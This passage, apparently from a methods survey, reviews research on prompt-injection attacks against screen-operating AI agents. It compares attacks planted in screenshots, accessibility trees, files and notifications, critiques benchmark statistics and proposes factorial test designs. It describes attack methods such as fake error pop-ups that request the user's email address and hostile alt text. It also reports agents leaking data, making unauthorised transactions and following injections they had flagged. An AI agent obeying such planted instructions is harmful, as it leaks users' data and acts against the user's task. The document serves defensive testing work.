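One objection to joint testing is that a sensible attacker picks whichever channel works best, so the higher single-channel success rate already measures the danger. The results from Liu, Li and colleagues fit this view well, as does a small comparison in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent read only the accessibility tree and in 11 of 105 when it also received screenshots. With so few successes, the true difference could be anything from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 10. Liao and colleagues found that adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot lowered attack success for nearly all the agents they tested.

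I don't think this shows that the joint test is unnecessary. The testers didn't need it in those cases, but they found that out by running it.

The objection also assumes that the tester knows which channel is strongest. The picture beat the text by 10 points in the experiment with Gemma, but the text beat the picture by 41 points in the phone experiment described below. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, found similar variation among files, messages and tool outputs. They placed the same injected content in 36 kinds of location across coding, tool-use and office tasks. Agents differed in which locations they trusted, and even advanced models acting as red-teamers could not reliably pick the most effective location.

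Single-channel results fail to predict a joint attack when the message is split across channels, because neither half does much alone. A tester who measured only the separate parts of the attack by Arif and colleagues would have passed a system that the whole attack usually defeated.

The larger single rate can also overstate the danger. Someone who posts a comment usually cannot keep it out of the tree, so a test that places the comment only in the screenshot measures an attack that this person usually cannot carry out. If the agent is better at recognising attacks in text, the attack can succeed more often in that test than it would in practice. The larger single rate is a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve only if the attacker can place content in that channel without it also appearing in the other.

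### Is it only repetition?

A joint attack usually shows the agent the same message twice. If it succeeds more often than either single-channel attack, the gain may come from repetition rather than from the second channel, and repeating the message within one channel might work equally well. Removing duplicates might help a defender if repetition explains the gain, but the defender has to protect both channels if the second channel explains it.

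An equal-exposure control, which puts both copies in one channel, can separate these explanations. A full set has five attack conditions: text once, text twice, picture once, picture twice, and both channels once. Drug researchers use a similar design, which Tang and colleagues call the sham experiment, where a drug is "combined" with itself. Because only one drug is involved, the effect of the double dose cannot be due to synergy between two drugs.

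The copies in the control have to match those in the joint attack in placement as well as number. Guo and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often on average when the instruction was in a project's documentation as when it was in a code or data file. In a test on a shop's page, an extra copy in a footer would therefore be a poor control for a joint attack that uses the pop-up. Guo and colleagues also varied whether the instruction came at the start, middle or end of a file, and a control should keep that constant too.

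The effect of filler text needs to be tested separately, because filler can weaken a single-channel attack and could make a joint attack look stronger than it is by comparison. In the CrossInject experiments, the average success rate was 71% with nothing added to the user's command, but 60% when a random string of the same length replaced the altered part of the command.

### MobileInject

In *MobileInject*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an equal-exposure control on agents that operate a phone. The agents worked on an emulated Android device and received both the rendered screen and a structured text description of the interface. The benchmark combines nine everyday workflows with 12 attacker goals, for 108 instances. The workflows include sending a message, adding a contact, writing an email, managing files and trading shares with play money. The goals range from leaking private data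 to making unauthorised transactions.

Each instance starts from a saved state, and the agent has up to 20 actions. After every action, a program checks the phone's state to see whether the agent has completed the user's task or achieved the attacker's goal. This is more dependable than asking a model to judge a transcript. The run stops as soon as the agent does either one or gives up. A successful attack therefore almost always counts as a failed user task too, even if the agent would have gone on to finish the task. This partly explains the paper's very low rates of completed user tasks.

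The main experiments paired nine models with two agent programs, MobAgent and M3A. Attacks achieved their goal in an average of 51.1% of runs with MobAgent and 50.3% with M3A, but individual results ranged from 12.0% to 85.2%. The agent program made a large difference for some models. For example, attacks on GLM-4.6V succeeded in 66.7% of runs with MobAgent and 14.8% with M3A. But with M3A the model also completed none of the users' tasks, and it adopted the attacker's goal in its written reasoning in 77.8% of runs, so the lower figure is not reassuring.

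To isolate the effect of the channels, Wang, Li and colleagues put the same instruction in the picture, in the text, or in both. The joint attack had the highest success rate. They then added the repeated conditions, using Gemini-2.5-Flash and averaging over four of the nine workflows:

| Condition | Copies in text | Copies in picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text once | 1 | 0 | 68.8% |
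| Text twice | 2 | 0 | 72.9% |
| Picture once | 0 | 1 | 27.8% |
| Picture twice | 0 | 2 | 27.8% |
| Both channels | 1 | 1 | 85.4% |

They also compared matched runs on all 108 instances. In 30 of them, the joint attack succeeded although both single-channel attacks failed. They attribute this to the picture tying the instruction to what is on the screen and the text making the instruction easy to act on. They call the result a "Cross-Modal Reinforcement Effect" and conclude that repetition alone cannot explain it.

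### How far the MobileInject result can be trusted

Two claims are mixed together here. The first is that adding a second channel helps the attacker more than adding a second copy in the same channel, which the equal-exposure control addresses. The second is that the channels reinforce each other, so that a joint attack succeeds more often than it would if each channel had an independent chance of fooling the agent. Testing this claim requires comparing the joint success rate with the rate expected under independence.

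These averages are compatible with two channels that work separately. From the single-channel rates of 68.8% and 27.8%, the independence formula predicts a joint rate of 77.5%, about 8 points below the measured 85.4%. But the measured rate is 41 of only 48 runs (four workflows with 12 goals each), and its 95% interval of roughly 75% to 95% includes the prediction. The prediction is also uncertain by about 10 points in either direction because it comes from similarly small samples. The capped sum is 96.6%, well above the measured rate.

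The control conditions suggest that the interaction may be larger than 8 points. If two copies in the text had independent chances of success, they should have succeeded in 90.3% of runs, but they succeeded in 72.9%. Instances that resisted one copy mostly resisted two. If resistance to text and resistance to pictures are correlated in the same way, the 77.5% prediction for the joint attack is too high and the interaction is larger than 8 points. The published averages do not show whether the two are correlated.

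The evidence that a second channel beats a second copy in the same channel is somewhat better. Adding a second copy to the text produced 2 more successes in 48 instances, while adding one to the picture produced 8 more, so the joint attack leads the doubled text by 6 instances, or 12.5 points. The strength of this evidence depends on which instances each attack won. If the joint attack won 6 that the doubled text lost, and the doubled text won none that the joint attack lost, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the split was 7 to 1, the figure is about 7%.

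Even those calculations treat the 48 instances as unrelated, although Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that instances share workflows and goals. When they allowed for this sharing in their own test of a defensive prompt, a drop of 13.0 points over all 108 instances had an interval from −3.7 to 33.3, which includes zero. A lead of 12.5 points over 48 instances is unlikely to be more certain.

#### The denominators

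Three of the four distinct rates in the table match whole numbers of successes in 48 runs (33, 35 and 41). The fourth, 27.8%, does not, since 13 successes would be 27.1% and 14 would be 29.2%. It does match 10 of 36 runs, which would mean three workflows, or 30 of 108, which would mean all nine. Using 27.1% or 29.2% instead would hardly change the independence prediction, but the picture attacks may have run on a different set of tasks from the others, in which case the conditions are not matched.

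The choice of workflows matters because attack success varied between them. Across all nine workflows, 77.8% of attacks succeeded against Gemini-2.5-Flash with MobAgent. The average was exactly 85.4% for the first four in the paper's list (messages, contacts, email and social posts) and 71.7% for the other five. If the control used those first four, it tested the joint attack on workflows where it did better than average. That would not bias the comparison if every condition used the same four, but 85.4% would be a poor estimate for the whole benchmark.

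The 85.4% may also not measure the plain joint attack. Wang, Li and colleagues give the same figure for a stronger version, which adds false signs of authority and presents the attacker's goal as a natural next step in the task. Presenting the goal this way raised the success of six other attacks by 5.6 to 16.7 points, so it would be surprising if the plain and strengthened joint attacks scored the same. If the joint condition in the control contained the extra persuasion and the repeated-text condition did not, the two conditions did not have equal exposure. A description of the wording in each condition would settle this.

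#### The 30 reversals

Wang, Li and colleagues do not name the model that produced what looks like their strongest evidence, the 30 matched instances where both single-channel attacks failed and the joint attack succeeded. They also do not count the instances where a single-channel attack succeeded and the joint attack failed. If there were 20 of those, the net interaction would be 10 of 108, or about 9 points, instead of the 28 points that the 30 instances suggest on their own.

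Chance could produce many of these reversals, in which only the joint attack succeeds. If the channels are independent and the joint attack succeeds in a given instance with probability r, both single-channel runs fail with probability 1 − r, so a reversal has probability r(1 − r). This is at most one quarter, or 27 of 108 instances, which is close to the 30 observed. An agent would reach that maximum only if the joint attack succeeded against it about half the time. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the overall rate is 77.8%, chance would account for at most about 19 reversals. If the observed reversals came from that model, chance probably doesn't explain all of them, though the shared workflows and goals again weaken the inference.

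Wang, Li and colleagues do not report rerunning the reversals. They repeated runs with different random seeds on another model, GLM-4.5V, where the attack succeeded in 88, 87 and 90 of 108 instances. Those totals are stable, but the argument from reversals depends on individual instances, whose results can change even when the total does not.

A rerun would need to cover all 108 instances in every condition. Repeating only the 30 would be misleading because they were selected for having one success and two failures. Even if only luck had separated those outcomes, some of the failures would become successes on a second try.

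## Why studies disagree about the weakest channel

Published experiments disagree about which observation channel attackers exploit most easily, which matters to a developer who can protect only one. In the MobileInject phone experiment, text was the stronger channel for the attacker. Liu, Li and colleagues found that, on small web tasks, attacks with a visual part did far better than text-only attacks. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found that models obey injected instructions more readily when they receive them as text than when the same words appear in an image. But Liao and colleagues found that nearly all their agents became harder to attack when they received an accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, which suggests that the added text helped protect them.

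These last three experiments changed different things:

| Experiment | What the agent received | Where the hostile content was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Always a screenshot and a tree | In one of them, or in both | The screenshot attack beat the tree attack |
| Zhang, Baroian and colleagues | Outside content as text or as a picture | In whichever form the agent received | Text beat pictures |
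| Liao and colleagues | A screenshot, with or without a tree | In everything the agent received | Adding the tree lowered attack success |

Liu, Li and colleagues extended the attack to another channel but kept the agent's input channels the same. Liao and colleagues gave the agent an additional input channel, which also carried the hostile text because that text was already on the page.

The three findings don't contradict each other, because a single agent could produce all of them. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed in 60% of runs when it reads only text (an accessibility tree) and in 40% when it reads only screenshots. When it reads both, they succeed in 24% of runs if only the text is hostile, 34% if only the screenshot is, and 36% if both are. Text attacks then succeed more often than screenshot attacks when the agent has one channel, but less often when it has two. Giving the screenshot-only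 agent the tree as well lowers the rate from 40% to 36%. Each finding still has weaknesses.

### One edit that reaches both channels

In the experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues, the attacking model saw the clean page and the user's task at every step. It chose where in the DOM to insert HTML, wrote the HTML, and could style it. In one example, a fake date-format error floats over the page during a date-picking task and asks for an email address. Each edit changed both the screenshot and the tree, but in the single-channel conditions the agent saw only one of the two changes.

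| Hostile channel | Task completed safely | Data leaked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 63.1% |
| Tree | 15.9% | 24.1% | 60.0% |
| Screenshot | 15.6% | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% | 48.5% |

All three attacks cut the share of safely completed tasks to about 16%. The tree attack disrupted the user's task as much as the screenshot attack did but led to a leak less often, so a tester who counted failed tasks instead of leaks would have found no weaker channel.

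Visual prominence may explain part of the screenshot's 10-point lead. A box floating over the task is hard to miss in the screenshot, but the same edit adds only a few lines to the tree. The experiment used the same edit in both channels, but its styling helps the attacker mainly in the screenshot. Repeating the test with the same words as ordinary page text would show how much of the lead depends on styling.

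The clean second channel may also matter, because the agent in a single-channel condition receives two views that disagree. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements without an attacker in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* They left the screenshot correct, changed one value in the page's structured text, such as the label of a highlighted button, and asked the model what the screen showed. With the screenshot alone, seven models answered 85% to 93% of 120 questions correctly. When the altered text was also present, they gave its value 41% to 79% of the time.

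Liu, Li and colleagues found that a hostile screenshot was more effective than a hostile tree, the opposite of what the previous result would suggest. But the tasks differ, since a changed label replaces one fact with another, whereas a fake form has to get the agent to do something new. Models may rely on the tree for labels and on the screenshot to decide what to deal with first, but neither experiment tested this.

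### The same words as text and as a picture

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues began with 21 pairs of harmless but conflicting commands, such as "reply in French" and "reply in German". They gave six models one command from each pair as text and the other as a picture. Each model almost always followed a command given alone, in either form. When given both, models followed the text between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the picture.

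The researchers used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary, which converts all outside text, such as documents and tool results, into black-on-white images before the model reads it. The user's request remains text. Pictionary never raised the attack success rate in tests on ten models with seven fixed attack templates. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking, the rate fell from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

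They then pooled attacks from two automated searches and seven human experts and replayed them on banking tasks. Pictionary still cut the rate from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

None of these agents operated a screen. The defence's own software also draws the hostile words in plain type, whereas on a webpage the attacker may choose their size, colour and position. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues exclude content that is already an image, including screenshots, so their result does not show that a screenshot-only agent is safer than one that reads text.

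Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, asked which attacks still work after this conversion. They took 191 documents with questions about them, planted a command in each, and gave six models the document as text or as page images. The models' instructions warned them not to trust the document. The planted command asked for one of three things: to append a marker after the answer, to put the marker and the answer on one line, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Each cell shows the attack success rate for text, then for images:

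| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

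Text was the weaker channel throughout, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the attacker's goal. A tester who tried only appending on Qwen would conclude that images are nearly safe, while one who tried only replacement would conclude that they are dangerous. Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Replacement failed in images, while the other two commands often worked.

How the command was presented mattered about as much. When the command had a page to itself and referred to the user's question, Qwen appended the exact marker in 51% to 59% of image runs, compared with 5% when the command was inside the document. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels and widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels each raised the rate of successful replacement by more than 25 percentage points. A second copy of the formatting command raised it by 24 points, though repetition barely affected appending.

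A stronger attack can also remove most of the gap between channels. When the attacker had one attempt at appending the command, Qwen was 37.4 points more vulnerable to text than to images. When the attacker could try eight versions of the command, the difference fell to 3.3 points. For GPT-5-nano, a clear gap remained after eight tries. A difference between channels can therefore reflect a poor choice of wording for one of them.

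### Reading an instruction and obeying it

If a model can't read small or blurred text, an image attack that relies on such text will fail regardless of how cautious the model is. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured this by giving four models 1,000 harmful requests as text and as images in twelve font sizes. At 6 pixels, between 0.3% and 24% of the images succeeded, depending on the model. The success rate rose steeply up to 10 or 12 pixels and then levelled off.

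Even at readable sizes, the gap between text and images varied by model. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the requests as text and at most 7.7% as images. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.6% and 21.6%. Qwen3-VL-4B complied at nearly the same rate for both, 48.9% and 48.2%. These were direct requests to a chat model, so the rates measure refusal of harmful content, not whether an agent abandons its user's task.

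Liu, Xu and colleagues tested legibility more directly by converting page images back into text with character-recognition software and giving Qwen the transcript. Qwen carried out 71.0% of the appending and formatting commands from the original text, 41.8% from the transcript, despite its recognition errors, and 1.1% from the image. Gemini could copy out and identify more than 90% of the commands in images, but it carried out only 38% of the appending commands and 58% of the formatting ones on the same documents. When the user explicitly permitted such commands, Gemini carried out all of them from unchanged images.

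Models often read instructions in pictures without obeying them, and their behavior also changes more generally when text arrives as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that seven models wrote much shorter answers and skipped step-by-step work when questions were in image form. That could make an agent less likely to carry out a long hostile instruction, or less likely to notice that something is wrong with the instruction.

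Qwen also stores a command differently depending on whether it appears as text or in an image. Liu, Xu and colleagues blocked the rest of the model from using the positions that held the hostile words. This cut the appending attack's success rate from 90.6% to zero with text, but only from 53.1% to 46.9% with images, because the part of the model that processes pictures had already spread the command across the page. The success rate with images fell to zero only when they blocked the whole page.

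Poor legibility can make pictures look like the safer channel, but it cannot explain the web experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues, in which pictures were the more dangerous channel.

### What training contributes

Developers train models mostly on text, and two explanations of the disagreement start from this fact. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that safety training therefore covers text better, leaving models less able to reject a deceptive picture. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues argue that training to follow instructions also uses mostly text, so models obey text more. They consider the two ideas compatible, because refusing harmful content and following an instruction are different behaviours. If so, an innocuous-looking instruction would work better as text, while an attack that looks suspicious when written out would work better as a picture. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5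 don't fit this neatly, since both complied with openly harmful requests less often in images than in text.

There is better evidence about obedience. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared four open models before and after training to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, that training raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4% to 69.0% and of image attacks from zero to 4.8%. But for the largest model, InternVL3.5-38B, text attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases and image attacks in 2.4% before that training, so it can't have created most of the model's gap between text and image attacks. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 42 cases per model and channel.

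In a separate experiment, they trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images. The success rate of image attacks then rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, although the training contained no attacks. They expect training for screen-operating agents to shrink the gap in the same way. If they are right, results from chat models will understate the risk from screenshots for specialised agents. This training effect doesn't explain the results of Liu, Li and colleagues, though, because their agent was Gemma-3-27B-IT, a general-purpose model.

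Liu, Li and colleagues also trained a smaller Gemma model to resist attacks on both channels. Their method, DMAST, has three stages:

- The model imitates successful runs by a larger model, some under attack and some not.
- It learns to continue the task on attacked pages. Another model, which sees both the clean and the attacked page, writes the reasoning to imitate and never mentions the attack.
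- It plays both attacker and agent against itself. The agent earns a reward only for completing the task without leaking data, and the attacker only for causing a leak.

The researchers tested each stage on web tasks that the model had not trained on and on about 100 harder tasks from VisualWebArena, a collection of simulated websites:

| Model after | Leaks, small tasks | Completed, small tasks | Leaks, VisualWebArena | Completed, VisualWebArena |
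|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Training on attacked pages | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| Self-play | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |

Self-play had its largest effect on leaks, which fell from 41.2% to 21.4% on VisualWebArena. That fall is about three times its standard error, but the rise in completed tasks, from roughly 6 to 10 in 100, could easily be chance. A defensive prompt without training cut leaks further, to 8.2%, but the agent completed only 3.1% of the tasks. With both the prompt and self-play training, the leak rate was 7.2% and the agent completed 8.2% of the tasks.

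All these attacks changed the screenshot and the tree together, so the results show that training on both channels can reduce joint attacks, but not whether it closed the gap between pictures and text. Running the tree-only and screenshot-only conditions before and after training would test the explanation Liu, Li and colleagues proposed.

### A second channel for the agent

Liao and colleagues tested agents in the RedTeamCUA sandbox, where a forum comment can lead an agent to delete desktop files without harming a real user. The benchmark combines 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals, for 216 scenarios. Each scenario has four wordings, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the attacker's instruction can be ordinary language or code. Agents started on the page that contained the attack, so poor navigation couldn't keep them from reaching it.

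The table gives attack success for screenshots alone and for screenshots with an accessibility tree. The middle column comes from a different experiment in the paper and covers only the detailed user requests.

| Agent | Screenshot, all requests | Screenshot, detailed requests | Screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 37.3% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 34.8% | 33.5% |
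| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 65.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 28.2% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.5% | 38.7% |
| Operator without safety checks | 30.9% | 21.1% | 20.7% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.5% |

Liao and colleagues compare the first and last columns and conclude that the tree lowers attack success for every agent except Operator. They suggest that the text helps agents recognise injections. Attempt rates support this, since they fell for all seven agents (for GPT-4o, from 92.5% to 79.2%).

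However, the two columns do not seem to cover the same cases. The screenshot rates match whole numbers of successes out of 832 to 834 cases, while the rates with the tree match whole numbers out of 212 to 216. The smaller set is about the size of the benchmark with one wording per scenario, and wording can greatly change the success rate. Without safety checks, attacks on Operator succeeded 41.4% of the time when the user's request was vague and 21.1% when it was detailed.

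If the runs with the tree used only detailed requests, the middle column is the right baseline, and the tree's benefit nearly disappears for three agents. If they used only vague requests, the benefit is larger than Liao and colleagues report. For GPT-4o and the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attack success fell by at least 8 points with any of the four wordings as the baseline, so the tree probably helped those two. Operator's apparent increase in attack success is small enough to be noise.

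The agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks with the tree. The completion rate fell from 76.8% to 60.6% for Operator and from 96.2% to 84.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that completes fewer tasks will also complete fewer attacks, even if it's no better at recognising them.

Other evidence that text helps recognition is mixed. Liao and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to find injections on 50 high-risk pages. GPT-4o detected 30% from screenshots and 8% from accessibility trees, while GPT-4.1 detected 2% from screenshots and 28% from accessibility trees. o4-mini detected 10% from each. Detecting an injection may not stop an agent from following it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models both as detectors and as agents on the same attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged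 that page as an attack in the detection test.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested the opposite addition, giving screenshots to an agent that already reads the tree, and found no clear difference. Both this comparison and the one by Liao and colleagues combine two effects, because the new channel gives the agent more information about the page and another copy of the attack. A tester could separate these effects by first adding a clean version of the new channel, to measure the effect of the extra information, and then switching to a hostile version, to measure the effect of the extra exposure.

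### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out which channel an attacker should prefer, a tester has to keep the agent's inputs constant and move only the hostile content between channels. Testing whether another input makes an agent safer requires keeping the page constant and changing only the inputs. Both tests should use the same model, agent software, user requests, attacker goals and number of attempts in every condition. They should also include more than one attacker goal, since Qwen resisted the appending goal in images but not the replacement goal.

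The message also has to be intact in every form. Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked that each injection in their benchmark appeared in the page's HTML, accessibility tree, screenshot and Markdown version. Even so, GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.7% of attacks in its best text format and 87.7% when a detection in any of the three text formats counted, so a result for HTML may not apply to an agent that reads the accessibility tree, although both are text. For screenshots, the tester should check that the message is legible at the resolution the model receives, because the original page may be sharper.

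Prominence is harder to equalise because it depends on size, colour and overlap in a screenshot but on order and labels in a tree, and these have no common scale. Two separate tests can deal with this. The first puts the hostile words in both channels as ordinary page content and measures how the model treats the same message in each. The second lets the attacker use whatever each channel allows, with equal search effort for both, and measures the risk to a deployed agent. The document experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues is close to the first test when the command sits inside the document. The web experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues is closer to the second test for screenshots, but its attacker wrote a single edit for both channels and did not have to find the best attack on the tree alone.

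## Choosing which channel combinations to test

An agent that reads four observation channels can meet hostile content in any subset of them. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, counting the clean page, before the tester varies the attacker's goal and wording or repeats any runs. Four steps shorten the list:

1. List the channels that the deployed agent reads.
2. Build a table of which attackers can write to which channels.
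3. Remove the combinations that no attacker can produce.
4. Rank the rest by possible harm and ease of access.

### Listing channels and attackers

The first list should come from a log of the deployed agent's actual input. For example, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates detectors of prompt injection in computer-use agents, uses an agent that receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree and sometimes the output of a tool. Each input has its own attack: a banner drawn on the screenshot, a hostile entry in the tree, and an altered tool output.

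Suppose the shopping agent reads the screenshot, the web page's accessibility tree, and the text of notifications and of files it opens, such as a television's manual. The user's browser blocks notifications from websites, and the shop is a marketplace that lets sellers write alternative text for their pictures.

| Attacker | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | File text | Notification text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
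| Customer who posts a review | Yes, but the words also enter the tree | Yes, alone if the review is off-screen | No | No |
| Seller with a product listing | Yes, alone through words in a picture | Yes, alone through alternative text | Yes, through a manual | No |
| Advertiser | Yes, alone if the tree omits the advertisement | Sometimes | No | No |
| Owner of the website | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone who can message the user | Yes, while the notification is on display | No | No | Yes |

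The reviewer and the seller can both reach the screenshot and the tree, but only the seller can put a message in the screenshot and keep it out of the tree. Recording only whether each can reach a channel would hide this difference. If the agent clicks an advertisement, the advertiser gains the same control over the page that opens as a website owner has.

Chen, Liu and colleagues made a similar map for the legal part of DTap, their red-teaming platform, where agents work for a simulated law firm. In their map, an intruder in the firm's case-management system could change case notes, an insider could plant a document, and a compromised research service could add comments to court decisions. They left out hostile HTML because these agents receive structured data, not rendered pages. They also left out false facts, such as an altered statute, which would mislead a human lawyer just as much.

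### Removing and ranking combinations

In the shopping example, a seller can produce any of the seven combinations of screenshot, tree and file. Someone who messages the user can produce two more: the notification's text alone, if the notification disappears before the next screenshot, and the text together with the screenshot. Adding the clean page makes ten of the 16 combinations. The other six pair a notification with a hostile tree or file, so they require a seller who can also message the user. A tester who thinks that likely should include those six as well.

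*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for attacks on nine simulated websites. Before each run, a program checks the proposed attack and rejects it if, for example, the website lacks the place where the hostile content would go or the wording doesn't match the attacker's goal.

A combination that no attacker can produce may still be worth running as a measurement. On a site with reviewers but no sellers, a hostile screenshot with a clean tree is unrealistic, but testing it may show why the joint attack works. The tester can create this combination by editing the agent's input directly, and should report the result separately from those of the attacks used to estimate risk.

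To rank the combinations, testers need a list of possible harms. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, lists unauthorised transactions, leaked information and tampering with other people's content. The shopping agent could buy the wrong television with a saved card, type the user's address into a fake form, or post a fake review. These harms depend mostly on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on which channel carried the message. Testers should therefore try the most harmful goal the agent could carry out with every combination, and can use ease of access to decide which combinations get the most attention.

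For the shopping agent, the order might be:

| Order | Hostile channels | Easiest attacker | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screenshot and tree | Reviewer | A customer account |
| 2 | Tree alone | Reviewer, writing off-screen | A customer account |
| 3 | Screenshot alone, file alone, and their other combinations without notifications | Seller | A seller account and a listing |
| 4 | Notification, with or without the screenshot | Someone who can message the user | The user's contact details |

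A review can reach every agent that visits the page, whereas a message reaches one user. The order would change if someone were likely to target the user personally.

An average over many goals can undo this ranking. Of the 326 malicious goals that Huang and colleagues wrote, 108 only have the agent open or browse an unwanted page, while 55 have it make a transaction. An average that counts each goal once gives the harmless detours about twice the weight of the transactions. Reporting success separately for each kind of goal avoids this.

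### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design runs every combination. With four on/off channels, each channel is hostile in eight of the 16 conditions and clean in the other eight, and the two sets match in every other respect. The difference between their average success rates is therefore that channel's average effect. The design can also measure how channels affect each other. For the screenshot and the tree, with the other two channels clean:

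interaction = joint rate − screenshot-only rate − tree-only rate + clean rate

This calculation predicts the joint rate by adding the two single-channel effects. Unlike the capped sum, it has no cap, and it corrects for the attacker's goal sometimes happening by accident.

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the full set of conditions. One such subset is the eight of the 16 conditions that have an even number of hostile channels: the clean page, the six pairs, and all four channels together. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) shows that a half chosen this way contains every setting of any three channels. With four channels, each setting appears exactly once.

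Testing only this half of the combinations makes some effects inseparable. In its eight conditions, whenever the screenshot and the tree have the same setting (both hostile or both clean), so do the file and the notification. The design therefore gives one combined estimate for the screenshot-tree and file-notification interactions, and no analysis can separate them. This half also has no conditions with a single hostile channel. The opposite half, with an odd number of hostile channels, includes all four single-channel conditions but lacks the clean page and the pairs.

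### Covering designs

A pairwise covering design only has to include every pair of settings at least once. The screenshot and the tree, for example, have four possible pairs: both clean, both hostile, only the screenshot hostile, and only the tree hostile. Four channels form six pairs of channels, so there are 24 pairs of settings to cover. The US standards agency NIST gives a design that covers all 24 in five tests, the smallest number possible. For the shopping agent, these are one test with every channel clean and four tests that each leave a different channel clean and make the other three hostile.

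The reason this works also explains how slowly the number of tests grows. The clean test covers "both clean" for every pair of channels. In the four other tests, each channel is hostile three times and clean once, in a different test for each channel. Any two channels are therefore hostile together at least once, and each is hostile once while the other is clean. In general, Lawrence and colleagues report that the smallest number of tests for k channels is the smallest n that satisfies

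C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five tests give C(4, 3) = 4 channels, and six give C(5, 3) = 10. A seventh raises the limit to 15.

Covering every combination of settings for any three channels takes more tests. The minimum is eight tests for four channels, which the even half achieves, and 12 for ten channels. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives a slightly larger set of 13 tests for ten on/off settings, which have 1,024 possible combinations.

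| Design for four channels | Tests | Clean page | Single-channel tests | Tests with exactly two hostile channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 16 | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| Even half | 8 | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Odd half | 8 | No | 4 | 0 |
| NIST's pairwise design | 5 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| NIST's design with hostile and clean swapped | 5 | No | 4 | 0 |

The last row consists of the four single-channel attacks and the attack through all channels. It is valid because swapping the two values of a channel preserves coverage, as Lawrence and colleagues note. Adding the clean page makes six tests, which is a reasonable starting point for an unfamiliar agent. But the screenshot and the tree are both hostile only in the test where every channel is hostile, so a successful attack in that test doesn't show which channels mattered.

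With only two channels, a pairwise design saves no test runs, because covering their pairs requires all four combinations. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which studies joint changes to images and questions, makes the same point about its two factors, the image version and the text version. Testers should always run the full factorial on an agent that reads only a screenshot and a tree.

### Finding failures is not measuring effects

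Covering designs come from software testing, where the aim is to trigger a bug at least once. They rely on what Kuhn and colleagues call the interaction rule, that one or two factors cause most failures and larger groups cause progressively fewer. In a distributed database at NASA, single settings triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two settings triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Kuhn and colleagues still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

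A covering design can give badly wrong answers about effects. Suppose that hostile notifications succeed in 60% of runs and the other three channels have no effect at all. NIST's five tests would give:

| Hostile channels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Tree, file, notification | 60% |
| Screenshot, file, notification | 60% |
| Screenshot, tree, notification | 60% |
| Screenshot, tree, file | 0% |

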